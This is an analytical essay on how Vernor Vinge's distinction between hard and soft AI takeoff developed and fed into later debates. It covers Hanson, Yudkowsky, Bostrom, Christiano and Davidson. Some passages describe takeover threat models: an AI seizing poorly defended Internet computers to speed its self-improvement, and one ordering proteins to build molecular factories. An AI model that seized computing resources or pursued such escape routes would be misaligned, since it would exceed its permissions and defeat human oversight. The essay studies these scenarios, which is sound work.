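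In the same issue, Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta was developing computer memory based on the human neocortex, thought people might build machines more intelligent than themselves quite quickly. He expected no runaway, however, because intelligence comes largely from experience and training, not just from brain size or algorithms. Copying weakens this objection, since all of a machine's copies can use its training, but the objection still applies to anything that none of them has learned yet.

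### The rise of humans among the animals

Vinge's other reason was the analogy he drew in 1993 with the rise of humans. He told Orban that he was thinking of hunters in the Old Stone Age, well before farming, who must have looked "preternaturally fast" to the local animals. Something smarter than humans might have an equivalent advantage over us.

Whether that would be enough for a hard takeoff depends on the size of the advantage, which the analogy doesn't specify, as Hanson had complained in 1998. If the transition needs work that would take people thirty years, minds a thousand times faster would finish it in eleven days, and minds ten thousand times faster in about 26 hours.

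The analogy also conflates two lengths of time. Once humans existed, they changed their surroundings quickly by the standards of other animals, but their evolution from earlier apes took millions of years and passed through many intermediate forms. The analogy therefore supports rapid change after superhuman minds exist, but gives little support for a rapid passage from human-level to superhuman minds. Vinge could answer that natural selection caused the earlier delay and that engineers don't have to wait for it. That may be right, but it is an argument about engineering, which the comparison with animals doesn't support.

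### Brooks's period

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took the opposite view in the same issue. He expected machines to become more intelligent generation by generation, under the usual economic and social pressures, and didn't expect a single technological "big bang" to bring a general AI to life. He concluded that the singularity would be "a period, not an event."

Brooks's main reason was how much remained to be done. A true general AI would need a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's manual dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. Getting all four might take ten years or a hundred. He also expected people to put the new technology into their bodies and heads, and so stay ahead of their machines. This is close to Vinge's hope for IA, but Brooks states it with much more confidence.

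The disagreement depends largely on whether an almost-finished AI is useful. If a machine with three of Brooks's four abilities is useful, companies will sell it, people will get used to it, and the fourth ability will arrive in a world that has already changed a good deal. If a mind does nothing of interest until every part works, as with the "catatonic" models in Vinge's 1993 essay, the intermediate generations will stay in the laboratory and people may notice only the last one. Brooks's case is stronger for robots, which have to acquire skills one at a time and be profitable along the way. He says less about what happens once a machine can do AI research itself, when the gaps between generations might shrink.

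Brooks had suggested that the singularity might happen without people noticing, and Vinge allowed for something similar. He replied that people would be most likely to disagree about whether it had happened under the Internet scenario. This matches his 2005 definition of a soft takeoff, whose beginning and end people might dispute. He also borrowed Hanson's image of a rising sea, in which the tasks only humans could do once formed a continent but had shrunk to an archipelago by the end of the 1900s. Water that rises slowly can still cover the last island suddenly, so the image allows either kind of takeoff. Vinge thought Digital Gaia would be harder to deny than the Internet scenario, because "reality itself would wake up" and everyday life would become palpably strange.

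### Four hours, or decades

In February 2007 Vinge gave a talk for the Long Now Foundation about futures in which software keeps failing and no singularity comes. In his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but he wrote nothing about its speed. The host, summarizing the talk, wrote that AIs would pass human ability with "shocking suddenness", but that phrase may not be Vinge's. The host also asked him how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to want to keep them as a backup. Vinge answered, "About four hours." He was probably joking, but the answer is consistent with his having a hard takeoff in mind.

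In the notes for his July 2010 talk, Vinge said he used to think the rise of humans was the best precedent for the singularity. He still considered it the most recent precedent, but now thought the Cambrian explosion might be more like what was happening. In that explosion, about half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex new forms of life appeared over millions of years. Vinge thought the coming era might see as much variety and change "in decades".

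The new analogy probably didn't change his view of takeoff speed much. The decades refer to the whole spread of new kinds of mind, and the first such mind could still pass human ability in an afternoon. He chose the analogy for its breadth, because AI, IA, networks and embedded processors were all advancing together. Their progress from year to year felt to him more like an avalanche than a trend, and he asked what would happen if most or all of them succeeded.

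Still, parts of the 2010 talk fit a slow transition better. Vinge asked whether the first minds to arrive would block the others, and noted that humans and their near-term enhancements were themselves a kind of first mover, "in a position to keep up with early events" and perhaps to influence them. That would be an odd thing to say about a change that took only four days. In 2005 he had hoped that IA might put people in that position. He later told Marshall that he didn't think the first mover would wipe out the rest this time, because cooperation was so profitable. This optimism also fits a soft takeoff better, since a machine that got four days ahead of everyone else might not need to cooperate.

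Interviewers seem never to have got Vinge to choose between a hard and a soft takeoff. In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), he said only that paths leading to a hard takeoff were "probably dangerous". When Marshall asked which was more likely, Vinge answered that the different routes would mix together, that the Internet route looked like a plausible soft takeoff, and that the others might be hard or soft, perhaps depending on whether there was an arms race. He added that his overall opinion on these issues hadn't changed much over the years. His last clear statement on speed came in Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), where he called the speed of the transition "perhaps the most dangerous issue".

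His views on particular routes did shift, as the table shows.

| Route | In 1998 | From 2005 to 2010 | In later interviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | High possibility of a hard takeoff | Hours, if one experiment succeeds (2008) | Hard or soft |
| IA | Perhaps slow to develop, perhaps explosive | Abrupt or gradual (2010) | Hard or soft |
| Internet and its users | Probably "gentle", as Metaman | Room to argue whether it has happened (2008) | Perhaps "the softest of takeoffs" (2018) |
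| Digital Gaia | "Very hard takeoff" | Perhaps time to plan (April 2005) | Hard or soft |

The largest change concerns Digital Gaia. In 1998 fine-grained networks of processors were Vinge's favourite bet and his example of a very hard takeoff. In April 2005 he used "the distributed scenario", apparently the same one, as an example of a soft takeoff. He didn't explain the reversal. The scenario could fit either kind of takeoff, since millions of processors might start to work together all at once or might take over the running of the physical world a few objects at a time. He told Roland Berger that such a world could become as volatile as a financial market, which can drift for years but can also crash in an afternoon.

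In the same interview he allowed that a hard takeoff could take "a few months (or a few hours!)". The longer figure is many times the 100 hours of 2005, but he still thought this would be too fast for any human planning.

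## How the question of speed passed into the debate over AI risk

Three of the people who commented on Vinge's concept in 1998, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, became leading participants in the debate over takeoff speed, but the documented links from that debate to Vinge are limited. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff*, an entry on a site where people discuss the dangers of advanced AI, lists his 2005 talk among its links. It also names him, Moravec and Kurzweil as people who thought a soft takeoff would be safer, but it doesn't credit him with the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff". Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he was "hardly" the inventor of the hard takeoff concept, and pointed to Good for the idea of an intelligence explosion. Vinge was using both terms by 1998, but that doesn't show he coined them.

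The meaning of "hard takeoff" had also changed. The wiki's definition covers any transition that takes minutes to months, including a two-month transition, which fits neither of Vinge's 2005 definitions.

### Hanson's growth eras

In 1998 Hanson complained that Vinge's analogy gave no way to tell how rapidly progress rises with the speed of thought. His *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in June 2008 in the same special issue of IEEE Spectrum as Vinge's essay, offered a forecast that doesn't depend on the speed of thought. On his blog, Hanson quoted Vinge as saying that the economic approach produced "spectacular insights while avoiding much of the distracting weirdness."

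Hanson divided history into eras of roughly steady growth. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years, and farming populations doubled about every 900 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years. Each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the last, and each switch took less time than the old economy had needed to double. If the next switch follows the pattern, Hanson wrote, the world economy's doubling time will soon fall to between a week and a month. His own figures give a longer range, since 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. If the switch is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution was, output will double yearly within three years of a noticeable break from trend, and may grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

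Two earlier switches are a small sample, and Hanson thought only a fool would be confident that every pattern would continue. But he also described a mechanism that could cause another switch. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could do most human mental work would relieve the economy's one permanent shortage, which is labor. Manufacturers could build these machines much faster than families and schools can raise people. The cost of computing also falls faster than the economy grows, and heavier use of computers would make them improve faster still. Hanson guessed that the first such machines would be whole brain emulations, detailed computer models made from scans of particular people's brains.

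None of this requires a mind better than a human one, and Hanson says his forecast doesn't depend on how quickly machines become more intelligent. He therefore predicts extremely fast change without the event that Vinge called the singularity. He also gives a number that critics can check against a record, while Vinge's analogy had no such number.

### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in late 2008. "Foom" is a sound effect that stands for an AI rapidly improving itself until it is far more capable than anything around it. Yudkowsky cared about speed because such a jump would leave people no time to see the danger and stop it, so the builders would have to get the AI's goals right beforehand.

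Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to bring very fast change. They disagreed mostly about whether one AI would get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%.

To explain his doubts, Hanson imagined UberTool, a company whose tools improve one another so well that it keeps them to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which developed the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s and meant to use its tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well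 as a few large ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Others had copied farmers and industrialists, and Hanson expected leaked ideas and shared standards to keep AI developers close together. In *How Different AGI Software*, he again argued that if human-level AI follows the usual pattern for software, a great many teams will build it, probably across many firms, and none will be very far ahead.

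Hanson also estimated how much improvement a single project would need to take over the world. Twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply its power by about a million, which he thought was "nowhere near enough." He guessed that the total increase needed was over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky's estimate was much smaller. He thought that after some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, it would need two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach molecular nanotechnology. Hanson's twenty insights come to about six orders of magnitude, so the two disagreed partly about how much power is enough.

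Yudkowsky argued that people had accumulated knowledge, inventing writing, science and computers, with brains that hardly changed. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would remove that limit. He compared the two situations to an investor who spends the interest on a bond and receives the same sum every year, and one who buys more bonds with it and gets compound growth. In symbols, the first case is *y* = *mt* and the second is d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which grows exponentially. Yudkowsky didn't think any such equation would describe a real AI, but he used the comparison to argue that Hanson's growth curves come from a past that lacked this feedback loop.

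Vinge's comparison with the rise of humans gives little idea of how hard it is to get from one level of intelligence to the next. Yudkowsky addressed this gap with evidence from natural selection, which had built better brains. It didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size. So a process with no insight had not met sharply diminishing returns by the time it produced humans. Hanson replied that evolution's clumsiness may mean that better designs exist, but it doesn't show that anyone will find them quickly. Seeing that a car's bumper is too heavy, he said, doesn't mean you know how to make a car. Yudkowsky's evidence is good up to the human level, but the takeoff happens above that level, where Hanson's reply seems right.

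In *Hard Takeoff*, one of the posts in the debate, Yudkowsky (2008) described another way for progress to jump. An AI running on a thousand processors calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet, or rents a large number of them. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, each later improvement will run on all the new hardware, and slow progress may turn into a runaway. This adds the step missing from Vinge's Slammer example, where the worm spread but never became more capable. Still, a tenfold speedup only cuts fifty years to five, so any further acceleration has to come from what the AI discovers in that time.

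Yudkowsky argued in the same post that self-improvement would either peter out or explode, since a gentle takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. A commenter called Phil objected that someone who gives up on quantitative predictions can't rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that human timescales are a small part of the possible range, and that you can judge this without predicting the course of a takeoff. Phil replied with a good point, that the process would start on a human timescale and have to get away from it, because people will spend years improving the AI before it can take over the work, and it will still depend on them for parts afterward.

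At the start of December Yudkowsky defined "fast" as weeks or hours. Ten days later he wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years, which makes sense if his main claim is that one AI gets far ahead. By Vinge's 2005 definitions, two years is a soft takeoff. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unprecedented. A takeoff could therefore be slow and still surprise everyone outside the project. Vinge's definitions don't cover this case because they link surprise to speed.

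### What return does intelligence earn?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the argument as a question about investment, asking how large a return an AI would get if it used its intelligence to make itself more intelligent.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The key number for a pile is *k*, roughly how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. Yudkowsky described a possible future for each range:

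- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Huge increases in effort bring small gains, so self-improvement soon stalls and life goes on much as before.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (*k* far above 1, with quick returns).** The first AI to get there improves itself so rapidly that it leaves the rest of the world behind.

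The speed depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it relied on the small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the neutrons that emerge at once had given the same *k* by themselves, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI can make some changes right away, such as rewriting its code, but others have to wait for a factory to produce new chips. Vinge's analogy was mostly about the wait, and Yudkowsky also asked how much each round gains.

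Yudkowsky's example of an explosion also includes delays. The AI emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, then uses the proteins to build molecular factories. Some of these laboratories deliver in 72 hours, so a single order would take most of the 100 hours in Vinge's definition. Yudkowsky gave no value of *k* for AI, and doubted that anyone yet understood thinking well enough to calculate one as Fermi had.

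### Clocks and doublings

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long a machine takes to get from the human level to far above it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. A moderate takeoff lasting several years is soft in Vinge's terms, so Bostrom was not necessarily forecasting Vinge's hard takeoff.

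In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence improves equals optimization power (the effort going into the improvement) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of making the system smarter). At a point he called the crossover, the system starts to provide most of the effort. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence, the pace of growth depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by only a fixed amount each month. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings, which would have to average ten hours each to fit into 100 hours.

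Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall, partly because a human-level AI could quickly read the whole Internet and its owners could buy it far more hardware. A commenter on the reading guide objected that developers would probably use both advantages before AI reached the human level. The commenter was right about reading, since developers trained language models on enormous amounts of text long before the models could do a researcher's job.

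Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed measuring the speed of takeoff by economic growth instead of by the machine's progress. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build, so someone will build it first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world. But a slightly worse version of Fermi's pile existed earlier the same day and had no such effect. Like Brooks's argument, Christiano's depends on the lesser AI being useful and in wide use for years.

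His test compares growth with earlier growth, so a takeoff can count as fast even if it lasts millennia. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the test to history over longer periods. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Both were fast takeoffs by this standard.

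A slow takeoff can also feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case where AI can substitute perfectly for people and its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as people do. Four years earlier, AI produced about an eightieth as much, so total output has almost doubled in between. A little growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff just qualifies as slow, although AI goes from almost nothing to three-quarters of the economy in five years. If AI output rose tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people, with no four-year doubling before it.

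The measures track different things, so the same events can be fast by one measure and slow by another. In case A below, AI spreads through the economy and doubles world output in four years, and then one laboratory's system goes from human-level to far superhuman in three days. In case B, a secret project takes three years to make the same advance while the economy barely changes, and then world output doubles within a year.

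| Measure | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vinge, 2005 | Hard by duration, but with obvious precursors | Soft by duration, but few people see it coming |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Fast | Moderate |
| Christiano, 2018 | Slow | Fast |

### Research that speeds itself up

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The key parameter in his model is how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) it takes to train the second AI than the first. A smaller gap means a faster takeoff. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he estimated that takeoff would last about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another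 year.

That is soft by Vinge's definition, but it might not give people the time he hoped a soft takeoff would. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world will have to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings far faster than human institutions are designed to work, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

When Hanson reconsidered his position in *Foom Update*, he noted that the impressive AI systems of the time had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement." If AI takes on a growing share of AI research, models would help build their successors, possibly at several companies at once. This differs from the scenario he and Yudkowsky had argued about, in which one program rewrites itself in secret.

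Such a takeoff would have obvious precursors, which fits poorly with Vinge's definition of a hard takeoff as one without them. In Davidson's model, AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive work arrives about three years before AI that could do all of it, and the earlier AI would be hard to miss. Vinge's earthquake comparison could still cover this case, but only if "without obvious precursors" means something much weaker than it sounds.

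But the warning might not show up in economic growth. World output is growing by far less than 19% a year. If automated research took off soon and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, no matter how much warning the laboratories had given.

The existence of precursors also doesn't determine how quickly the last stage would go. If AI did its share of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1.25 times as fast with an AI share of 20%, ten times as fast with 90%, and a hundred times as fast with 99%. AI's share could therefore rise quite smoothly while most of the acceleration came at the very end.

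Whether it could get that far depends on the parts of research that faster thinking can't speed up. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 6* cites, argued that slower processes would soon hold faster thought back. In AI research these include experiments and training runs, which need computing power as well as ideas. If these processes can't go any faster, a year's progress will fit into Vinge's 100 hours only if they take up little more than 1% of that year.
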